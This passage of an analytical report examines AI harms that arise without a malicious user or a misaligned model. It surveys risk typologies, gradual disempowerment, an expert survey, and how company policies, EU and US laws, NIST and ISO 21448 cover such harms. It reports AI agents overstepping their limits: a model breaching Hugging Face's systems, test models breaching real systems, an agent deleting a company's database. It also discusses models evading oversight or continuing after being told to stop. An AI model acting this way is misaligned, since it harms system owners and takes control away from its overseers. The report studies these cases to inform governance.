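The definitions also support DeepMind's position. Faults that every copy shares usually come from training, and under the company's broad sense of "knowingly", many of them count as misalignment, which its researchers do study. The errors that still count as "mistakes" are often due to missing local facts, such as the condition of one transmission line, and are less likely to occur everywhere at once. A lack of skill, such as failing to recognise sarcasm, can still affect every copy. This reply is a good defence of DeepMind's research plan. It is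 less useful for judging whether harm without a culprit can be severe, because many of the training faults that DeepMind counts as misalignment involve no misbehaviour in the everyday sense.

The weak point in this reply is that somebody has to take the precautions. A grid operator has to turn down a cheaper automated controller, and a company has to release its product in stages while a competitor releases everything at once. Uber removed safeguards from its test cars when it needed them most. Whether companies take precautions depends heavily on incentives, which DeepMind's researchers class under structural risks, a category they also leave out. Their ranking is plausible if organisations use the four precautions, but much less secure if competition discourages their use.

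### Critch and Russell's six types

Many people who worry about harm without a culprit do not expect a single huge error. Critch and Russell sort risks to whole societies into six types, based on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they cause it deliberately.

| Type | What happens | Is ill intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Systems from many creators do harm together, and nobody is mainly responsible | No |
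| 2. Bigger than expected | A system that was supposed to have little effect has a very large one | No |
| 3. Worse than expected | A system that was supposed to benefit society harms it | No |
| 4. Wilful indifference | Creators know about a harmful side effect and accept it | No, but they foresee the harm |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals build or use AI to do harm | Yes |
| 6. State weaponisation | States use AI in war or to repress people | Yes |

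Half of the types can occur without ill intent. The fourth type resembles the case of Grace's businessman Bob, who foresees a bad future and buys the system anyway.

Critch and Russell illustrate the first type with a story called "The Production Web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and it works so well that it gradually replaces the managers. Firms that keep human staff are slower and more expensive, so they automate or close. The automated firms prefer to trade with one another, because people slow deals down. Eventually a group of them in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing can supply all of one another's needs. For a long time nearly everyone benefits, because goods are cheap and people who lose their jobs get generous payments. But the companies no longer need human workers or customers, and their activities are too complicated to audit. By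 the time people agree that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

No company in the story sets out to hurt anyone, and each system pursues the kind of success that its company's leaders used to pursue. But the story is fiction, and several of its steps are open to doubt. Automated companies would still have owners, who also need food and water. Governments could tax the companies, require them to keep readable records or cut off their electricity. Critch and Russell answer that industries can be very hard to control once people depend on them, and they cite the fossil fuel and tobacco industries, which resisted regulation for years. Those industries are evidence that harmful businesses can survive for decades after people recognise the harm, but unlike the companies in the story, they have always needed workers and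 customers.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk develops through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These wear down a society's ability to cope, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

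Bales develops a similar idea under the name "polycrisis". His argument has three parts: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact and become much worse than they would have been separately, and the result will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. In symbols, the second part says that for two harms A and B:

harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

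For example, a hospital can keep treating patients through a power cut if its computers keep the generators running, and through a computer failure if it has power and staff can work from paper. If both happen on the same night, patients may die who would have survived either one alone.

Bales assumes that power remains divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit, so his argument does not depend on a rogue superintelligence. His list of harms includes accidents and falling wages, but also cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, so his model only partly concerns harm without misuse.

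Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately sets aside the benefits of AI, such as better cyber defence. Interactions can also reduce harm. A society that has been through one large computer failure may keep better paper records and so suffer less from the next. The harms Bales lists also start out small compared with an existential catastrophe. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a tiny fraction of the country's economy.

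According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, each step from a local failure to an existential outcome needs its own evidence. The failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and recovery has to become impossible. Even an unprecedented global disaster could leave scattered survivors who eventually rebuild. Kasirzadeh and Bales have better evidence for the early steps, since AI already causes several kinds of harm and crises sometimes make each other worse. The last step, in which societies lose the ability to recover, is a hypothetical scenario.

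### One model in many institutions

Institutions that use the same model can also do harm without any dramatic failure. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, each with a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is about one in 10 million. If they all follow the verdict of the same model, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an employer that checked only its own results would not notice that applicants were now far more likely to be wrongly rejected by all ten.

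Critch and Russell describe a fictional case in which such errors reinforce themselves. Employers use a public algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some eventually steal to meet their needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people. The algorithm learns from these arrests and becomes more confident in its predictions. Each step is of a familiar kind, and the software does what its users want throughout.

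Kim and colleagues found in tests that models from different companies share many of their errors, so buying from several companies would help less than one might hope. The tests do not establish how often real employers or banks would make the same errors, because that also depends on the instructions they give the model and on how closely people follow its output.

There are two good objections to this worry. First, human institutions share errors too. For much of the twentieth century, a woman could expect many employers to reject her for the same bad reason. Second, a shared model is easier to correct, because an auditor who finds a bias in it can fix it for every employer, whereas nobody could have removed a prejudice from thousands of managers at once. The strength of the second objection depends on whether anyone outside the company that makes the model can examine it, and whether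 rejected applicants learn that the same model judged them each time.

### The gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. The paper's central idea, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, is that power is spread as widely as it is today partly because economies, states and cultures need people's labour, thinking and consent.

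A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, because their work funds it. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out an outrageous order. If AI systems do most of the work, tax revenue comes from a few companies, strikes cause little disruption, and a program can replace an official who refuses. Elections may continue, but the government has fewer practical reasons to care about their outcome. Each step toward this can look sensible, since the automated service is usually cheaper or better than the one it replaces.

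States that rely on oil revenue provide a partial test. Many political scientists think these states are less accountable to their citizens because they need less tax from them, though the size of the effect is disputed. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, is a clear exception. If the comparison holds for automation, countries that strengthen their institutions before it becomes widespread have a better chance of staying accountable to their citizens.

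People who don't work can also keep their influence. Pensioners are powerful in many democracies because they vote in large numbers, and children have legal protection although they have neither jobs nor votes. A supporter of Kulveit's argument would reply that pensioners and children have always lived alongside working adults who care about them and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has observed a society in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

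*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing decisions to AI disempowers people permanently only if they have no realistic way left to regain control, such as overruling the system, replacing it or changing the law. Some of this delegation is already happening, but permanent disempowerment is a prediction.

### Whether institutions adapt in time

The most important objection to all the slow scenarios is that people notice problems and respond. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced new limits on sudden price movements in individual shares. Workers who lost bargaining power during industrialisation formed unions and won the vote. A forecast that assumes institutions will not adapt to AI is probably wrong.

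Lead partly supports this objection, because institutions did adapt to the harm, but it injured several generations of children in the meantime. Critch and Russell use lead as an example of harm that builds up from tiny amounts. No single meal contains enough to notice, but years of exposure damage people's mental health. Regulators now limit lead in food and have banned it from petrol. However, companies began adding it to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021.

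The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the capability–control gap as the difference between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control it. The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. A widening gap doesn't by itself prove danger, because safeguards may start with a comfortable margin and neither quantity has an agreed unit of measurement. But if AI compresses decades of change into a few years, a response as slow as the one to leaded petrol would come too late.

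Adaptation also requires working institutions. Courts, newspapers and elections corrected many earlier abuses of technology. The accumulative scenarios are most worrying where AI weakens these institutions, for example if voters cannot tell which reports are true or a regulator relies on the companies it supervises for expertise. The objection that society will adapt is much stronger against harms that do not weaken them, like a faulty trading program, than against a gradual loss of human influence.

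### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 people. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

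They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the average chances of a catastrophe for some of the most relevant risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or failure | 21.5% | 12% |
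| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, in which a race leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information that AI spreads inadvertently | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts judged a catastrophe from competition about as likely as one from misaligned AI. Their estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competition alone, so the order of the middle rows means little. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked only 20th of the 24 risks for severity, which fits DeepMind's view that honest error is less dangerous. But it ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been thinking of harms that the severity scale did not capture well.

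The percentages are opinions and may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do so. The experts were also not trained forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but with a far stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

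The definition of catastrophe may matter even more. It includes a loss of $100 billion over five years, which is $20 billion a year, and some experts used that annual figure in their comments. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. A 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe from false information is much easier to believe if catastrophe includes steady financial losses than if it means a million deaths.

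Combining the figures would also be a mistake, because the risk categories overlap and one disaster could involve several of them. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for an overall chance, and they warn against inferring one from the results.

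Most of these biases affect every row of the table to some extent, so the comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages. That comparison gives little support for treating structural risks as minor. The team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that competition between companies, the replacement of human labour and market concentration may be difficult to address through safeguards on AI models alone. DeepMind's researchers would probably agree, since they gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks to others.

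## Which safety frameworks cover these harms

Companies, governments and standards bodies have written frameworks for managing the risks of AI. To judge whether a framework covers harm without misuse or misalignment, it helps to know whose conduct it applies to, what triggers a duty, what must happen afterwards, and which of the three mechanisms it would cover (misplaced trust, unclear scope, or working parts that fail in combination).

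Frameworks that grew out of product safety base duties on how people use a system. They cover much more unintended harm than frameworks for the strongest models, which mostly base duties on what a model can do.

### The developers' own policies

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its strongest models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one. All of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without added protections.

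Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is typical. Version 3.1, released in April, was still the newest edition in September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google sets thresholds for help with weapons, help with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It treats all three as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors", so these thresholds don't cover well-meaning users. Its other thresholds concern models that could get round human oversight or greatly speed up AI research. The framework includes structural risks only as something that very fast AI research might make worse.

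If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google considers its severe risks acceptable for release, because it should not have the capabilities to add much to them. This reasoning works for weapons, since a model that knows little chemistry can't help anyone make nerve gas, but it works poorly for mistakes, which often happen because of something the model can't do or doesn't know. In DeepMind's example, the AI causes a power cut because it doesn't know that a transmission line is worn, and a weaker model would be more likely to make this mistake. Capability still matters indirectly, because people give stronger models more access and check them less.

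The April edition also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, so a framework of this kind can cover harms short of catastrophe. So far Google has set only two, one for weapons and one for models that understand their situation well enough to evade basic oversight.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The last comes closest to covering harms without a malicious user or a misbehaving model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, conditions that also make misplaced trust and unclear scope more dangerous. But the system must also have some capacity for subterfuge, and the developer should then show that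 it will not carry out sabotage. Anthropic includes cases where someone has "inadvertently" directed a system towards sabotage, for example through careless training, but an AI that damages a power grid because it misunderstood a maintenance record has not committed sabotage.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the state of its protections. Each report must describe any cases where the company's practice differed from the account in the previous report. This is a stronger follow-up than most companies promise, but it applies to the catastrophic risks covered by the policy, which Anthropic describes as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

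### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusual in giving explicit criteria for which risks it tracks most closely. By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk has to meet all five criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
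- Tests of the model's capabilities can measure it.
- The harm could be severe.
- It is new, meaning that people could not have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

Overreliance on medical chatbots would probably not meet several of these criteria. Testing a model is a poor way to measure it, because Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam results were only weakly related to how well people did when using it. People also followed bad medical advice from websites long before 2021. A gradual loss of skill among doctors is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible. A fault in one model that 1,000 hospitals share would be more likely to meet the severity and immediacy criteria, but its effects would depend on how the hospitals had set up the model, which a capability test can't measure.

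The safeguards OpenAI describes have the same gap. An appendix lists one set for malicious users, one for a misaligned model and one for security, but no comparable set for when a cooperative model and an honest user misunderstand each other.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework because its models were reaching the highest thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework on 1 September, when the company announced that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. A heading in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the aim after release as protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale", so the old two-way division of AI risk still shapes how the company presents its work.

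These policies can cover a failure with no malicious user or misbehaving model in one case, when an agent breaks into a computer to finish a harmless task. The rewriting came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that Anthropic then found its own models had breached real systems during tests, and describes growing evidence that models can carry out attacks in pursuit of broader goals. An agent that overreaches in this way probably has enough skill to have reached a cybersecurity threshold as well. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed no such skill, only a token with too many permissions.

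### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

The Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention intent. The risk has to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, for instance through harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include major accidents and threats to public mental health. The code also lists a tendency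 to hallucinate among the model features that can lead to systemic risk.

Whether misplaced trust qualifies depends largely on whether the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A much weaker chatbot could also have given the man with the bromide bad advice, so that risk is hard to attribute to such capabilities. The argument for inclusion would be much stronger if hundreds of hospitals stopped checking a model because it was nearly always right, since that risk would exist only because the model was so capable.

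Developers decide which risks to identify beyond the four compulsory ones, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only those four. OpenAI (2026) published this separate document in May 2026 to explain how it complies with European and Californian law. The framework describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which hardly fits the flattering update to ChatGPT, because nobody had planned the flattery. Its weapons category includes chemical and biological "attacks or accidents", so it could cover a chemist with no bad intentions who caused a large accident with a model's help.

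The code covers a much broader range of harms once they have occurred. Developers have to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, including a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident can qualify even if there is only one victim, the model contributed indirectly, and nobody intended harm. The first report is due within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health.

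If a European spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's advice, the developer would have good reason to report it, even if its pre-release assessment had not included that risk. The reporting duty helps only if the developer learns of the case and of its model's part in it.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that apply to developers of the strongest models, but only California's was in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

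California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
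- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

If an AI agent with permission to manage a regional power grid misread a maintenance record and cut the electricity in a heatwave, killing 60 people, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition. The harm is large enough, but the case involves no weapon or cyberattack, and the agent stayed within its permissions. A person who made the same honest mistake might at worst be charged with manslaughter, which is not on the list. If the agent had found a way to continue after its operators ordered it to stop, the same deaths would fall inside the definition, but the case would then look like misalignment.

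SB 53's limit to a single incident also excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents. If a model harmed one patient in each of a thousand clinics, the law would not count the total harm as a catastrophe.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, even if there is only one victim. The law does not define "loss of control", but it might cover an agent that went beyond its instructions and injured someone. This is the most likely way for overreach to come under the law. Harm from a doctor following a model's wrong recommendation would not count, because nobody lost control of the model.

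New York originally passed a different definition, but amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's law, so a well-meaning user's mistake falls outside it in much the same way. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. Illinois's similar law adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits can check whether a company follows its framework, but they will do little about overreliance if the framework never mentions it.

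*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that frontier safety frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian and New York laws and for the EU AI Act, which helps explain why these laws resemble the companies' policies. What a company leaves out of a voluntary policy may therefore influence what a later law leaves out.

### The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses

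The AI Act has a separate set of rules for AI systems used in certain high-risk areas, such as medical devices, the safety of electricity supply, recruitment, exam marking and visa decisions. These rules apply regardless of how capable the model is, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk.

Providers have to manage the risks of a system when people use it for its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. They also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which doesn't have to be malicious and can result from a system's interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The duty can therefore cover some of the harm that arises when parts that work individually fail in combination.

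The two concepts depend on each other. If a provider had to consider only the intended purpose, it could avoid most responsibility by writing narrow instructions. For instance, it could sell a diagnostic tool to busy clinics with instructions that doctors must reach an independent diagnosis before looking at the screen. The provider can foresee that many doctors will look at the screen first, so it has to plan for that too.

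Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it gives recommendations for human decisions. Under a different article, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

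Few laws address misplaced trust so directly, but awareness does not always prevent it. In experiments, people who had been trained and warned still missed planted errors. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, usually requiring two people to confirm a match separately. A similar rule did little to protect the people accused of cheating in the English test that Hoffmann describes.

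The article is also not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them. They will now apply to most of the listed uses, including recruitment and visas, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Providers will then have to monitor their systems after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents.

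Even when fully in force, the rules will miss many of the best-documented honest harms. A general chatbot that answers a question about salt is not normally a high-risk system. The Act lists tools that help judges research the law, but not tools for lawyers, so it would not have covered the lawyers' use of AI in *Mata v. Avianca* as high-risk. Most coding agents would not be covered either, including the one that deleted PocketOS's data. The AI that runs a power grid would be covered, and its provider would have to consider missing maintenance records before it was switched on.

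### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that designs, sells or uses AI, with no threshold. An organisation that adopts it assigns responsibility for AI risks, describes the setting in which it will use a system, measures the risks, and acts on them.

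Describing the setting is the most useful step for catching harms that involve no malicious user or misbehaving model. Organisations have to record what a system is for, who will use it, how skilled those people are and how the system will be supervised. A clinic that did this before buying the X-ray tool might notice that its doctors would have no way of knowing which patients' X-rays the tool often misreads.

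In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks. One is false output that a system presents with confidence. Another covers relations between people and AI, including automation bias and overreliance. A third covers parts from different suppliers that an organisation combines without being able to trace their faults. The profile therefore clearly covers misplaced trust and failures of combination. It covers unclear scope less fully, understandably, since it predates the widespread use of agents that can delete files.

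The NIST framework's weakness is that NIST can only recommend, not require, that organisations monitor their systems, plan for incidents and tell affected people about errors. A company can therefore use the framework's methods without covering the same range of harms. OpenAI, for example, says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the NIST framework informs its approach, but limits the document to four risks.

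### A car standard for hazards without a fault

The closest match to this class of harm is ISO 21448, an international car-industry standard published in 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed. Hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, fall under a separate standard, ISO 26262.

Such a hazard arises when a situation, called a triggering condition, exposes an insufficiency in the system. The insufficiency can be a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can perceive or do. In the Tempe crash, the insufficiency was that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the triggering condition was Elaine Herzberg crossing there with a bicycle. The first version of the standard appeared in 2019, the year after her death.

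The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, such as taking their eyes off the road because the car seems to steer itself well. It excludes deliberate tampering. The frontier frameworks separate honest from malicious use in almost the same place, but they cover malicious use instead.

Engineers who follow the standard divide driving situations into four groups, according to whether they know about a situation and whether it is dangerous. They want to shrink the two dangerous groups. Situations that are both dangerous and unknown are the hardest, because nobody can write a test for something they have not thought of. The search works roughly like this:

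1. The engineers describe what the function should do, where it should work and what the driver has to do.
2. They look for possible insufficiencies and triggering conditions by combining things such as weather, road layouts, sensor limits and drivers' habits. STPA, Leveson's method, is one way to do this.
3. They test the dangerous situations they have found. If the risk is too high, they improve the design, restrict where the function works or change what the driver sees.
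4. They look for situations nobody has listed, using simulations with random variations and long drives on public roads. Whatever they find joins the known situations and goes back to the second step.
5. They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and continue to watch for new situations after the car is on sale.

The fourth step needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose a company decides that an emergency brake may activate for no reason at most once in a million kilometres. By the same arithmetic as for the grid operator's test decisions, it needs about 3 million test kilometres without such an event to be 95 per cent confident that it has met the target, or about 4.7 million if one event occurs. The company has to justify the target itself, for example by comparison with accidents in ordinary cars.

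The distance driven alone doesn't show how many kinds of unusual situation a test fleet has yet to meet. Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate to approximate the chance that the next unusual situation will be of a new kind. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of unusual situations recorded. If a fleet records 5,000 unusual situations and 100 kinds have occurred only once, the chance is about 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2 per cent. If every kind has turned up many times, the search is probably near its end, at least for the roads and weather in the test. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the missing kinds are.

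AI researchers already do something similar to the fourth step. AutoElicit, for instance, searches for harmless instructions that make an agent do something unsafe. The full method is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because it starts from a description of what the system is for. An emergency brake has one job on a limited set of roads, but people ask a chatbot about subjects as varied as salt, contracts and suicide. The method would suit a product with a narrower job, such as an agent that only tidies up old branches. The company that builds the product would be better placed to apply it than the company that trained the model.

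### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Whose conduct it looks at | What triggers a duty | Which mechanisms it would catch | What has to happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's safety framework | The developer, attackers and misaligned models | A capability | Almost none | The company updates its risk assessment and safeguards |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The developer, attackers and misaligned models | A capability, or heavy reliance on a system capable of subterfuge | Almost none | Regular public Risk Reports |
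| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The developer, attackers and misaligned models | A capability | Unclear scope, if the agent also has dangerous skills | Safeguards that leaders review before release |
| EU code of practice | The developer | A capability before release, an incident afterwards | Potentially all three, mainly after serious harm | A report within 2 to 15 days |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer | A capability before release, an incident afterwards | Perhaps unclear scope, as "loss of control" | A report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York; audits in Illinois |
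| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Provider and deployer | A use | Misplaced trust, and some of the other two | Monitoring, correction and incident reports, from December 2027 |
| NIST framework | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | Voluntary adoption | Misplaced trust and failures in combination | Nothing compulsory |
| ISO 21448 | The vehicle's makers, who must allow for drivers' mistakes | A use | Misplaced trust and failures in combination, in road vehicles | Monitoring for new dangerous situations |

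The frameworks are weakest at covering harms that occur when the scope of an agent's task is unclear. Frameworks about use mostly assume that a system produces a recommendation or performs a fixed function. Frameworks about capabilities assume that a agent causing damage is either obeying an attacker or resisting control. Neither assumption fits an agent that deletes a colleague's work because it misunderstood the instruction "clean up old branches".

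### How the International AI Safety Report classes these harms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides these harms between malfunctions, which include unreliable output, and systemic risks, which include excessive trust in AI as a threat to human autonomy. It has no separate category for a harm that needs both an unreliable answer and a person who trusts it.

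The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition had covered. It kept reliability and autonomy. A focus on the most capable models therefore doesn't rule out taking seriously the harms that involve neither a malicious user nor a misbehaving model, and the developers need another reason to leave these harms out of their frameworks.

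### The case for a narrow remit

Developers limit their frameworks mainly to prioritize the most serious risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also describes a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Anthropic wants its policy to cover the central measures against the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than every obligation. A safety team deciding whether a model could help someone start a pandemic should not have to deal with much less serious problems at the same time.

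The developers also say they manage other risks elsewhere, so a narrow framework does not prove that a company considers only the harms it covers. Anthropic has a usage policy and studies effects on society, Google refers to its AI Principles, and OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many less severe harms.

A threshold also has to be practical to test. A developer can test whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but not how tired the doctors will be in a hospital it knows nothing about. Hospitals and other deployers can find that out, so it makes sense to give them the duty to do so, as the EU does in part.

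Critics doubt that the other work is an adequate substitute. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk, including persuasion, which the company decided to handle outside the framework. The exclusion matters because risks covered by the framework can stop a launch. When OpenAI released the flattering update to ChatGPT, it had no test for flattery that could have blocked the launch. It partly conceded the critics' point when it later promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to hold a model back.

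Incidents that each fall below a high threshold can also add up to a large total. Suppose that 100 million people each have one conversation a week with a chatbot about their health, and that one conversation in 20 million leads to a death that a better answer would have prevented. That is five deaths a week, or about 260 a year, yet no single incident comes near 50 deaths, let alone thousands. The chatbot may well save more people than it harms, but nobody can establish that without counting both.

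*A Different Approach to AI Safety* objects to the emphasis on models, arguing that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system. It mentions tools that turn recorded medical consultations into notes. Researchers found that these tools had added racial commentary, violent language and treatments that nobody had given. A doctor who later read the notes would have no reason to doubt them. Transcription is not a dangerous capability, so a frontier framework would not call for testing it.

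The strongest argument for a narrow remit is practical. It is a good reason not to set a capability threshold for overreliance, but it doesn't justify leaving harms without a malicious user or a misbehaving model out of incident reporting. Reporting requires no prediction, and the EU already counts injuries whether or not anyone intended them. OpenAI has an internal plan for a broad range of safety incidents, which includes reports from users and employees and root-cause analysis, so it already has much of what it would need to report these harms too.

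Developers can also test for some of these failures before release. They already measure how often agents exceed their instructions, and Anthropic has measured how often people approve a dangerous command. A company could decide in advance what result would delay a launch, as it does for weapons risks. The tests would miss failures that depend on conditions at a particular hospital or office, so deployers would still need duties too. They currently have none under these frameworks for most uses of chatbots and coding agents.

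## Who is morally responsible

A company can comply with every framework that applies to it and still deserve blame when its system hurts someone. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering crossed no capability threshold, yet OpenAI said launching it had been the wrong decision. When nobody meant harm, however, it is often hard to say who deserves blame, and some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody does.

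### The usual conditions for blame

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that harm could follow. A driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel is not usually blamed for the crash, because the driver had no control over it. Nor is a nurse who unknowingly gives a patient a mislabelled drug, unless something about the label should have made the nurse suspicious. The "should have known" condition matters most for harm without misuse or misalignment, because it allows blame for carelessness as well as malice.

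Misplaced trust mainly raises doubt about whether a person meets the knowledge condition for responsibility. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading of a scan could have rejected it, but did not know it was wrong. Whether the doctor should have known depends on what people can reasonably expect of a reviewer. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, and it seems unfair to blame one person for failing at a task that almost everyone fails. It is easier to blame a manager who knew of such results and still made one reviewer the only safeguard.

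The condition about control is harder to apply when the scope of a request is unclear. Someone who asks an agent to clean up old branches chooses the goal but leaves the choice of commands to the agent. The user could have stated a limit, but only if they had realised that the agent needed one.

When working parts fail in combination, several people each have a little control and knowledge. The rental company knew how its anti-theft device worked and the ferry operator knew how its boats moved, but neither knew what would happen when the two were combined.

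The AI system is not a plausible target for blame either. The agent at PocketOS wrote what Crane called a confession, but it could not compensate anyone and had nothing to lose from punishment. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" causes confusion on this point. Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can adopt and act on moral principles. A system can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without being a moral agent.

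### Matthias's responsibility gap

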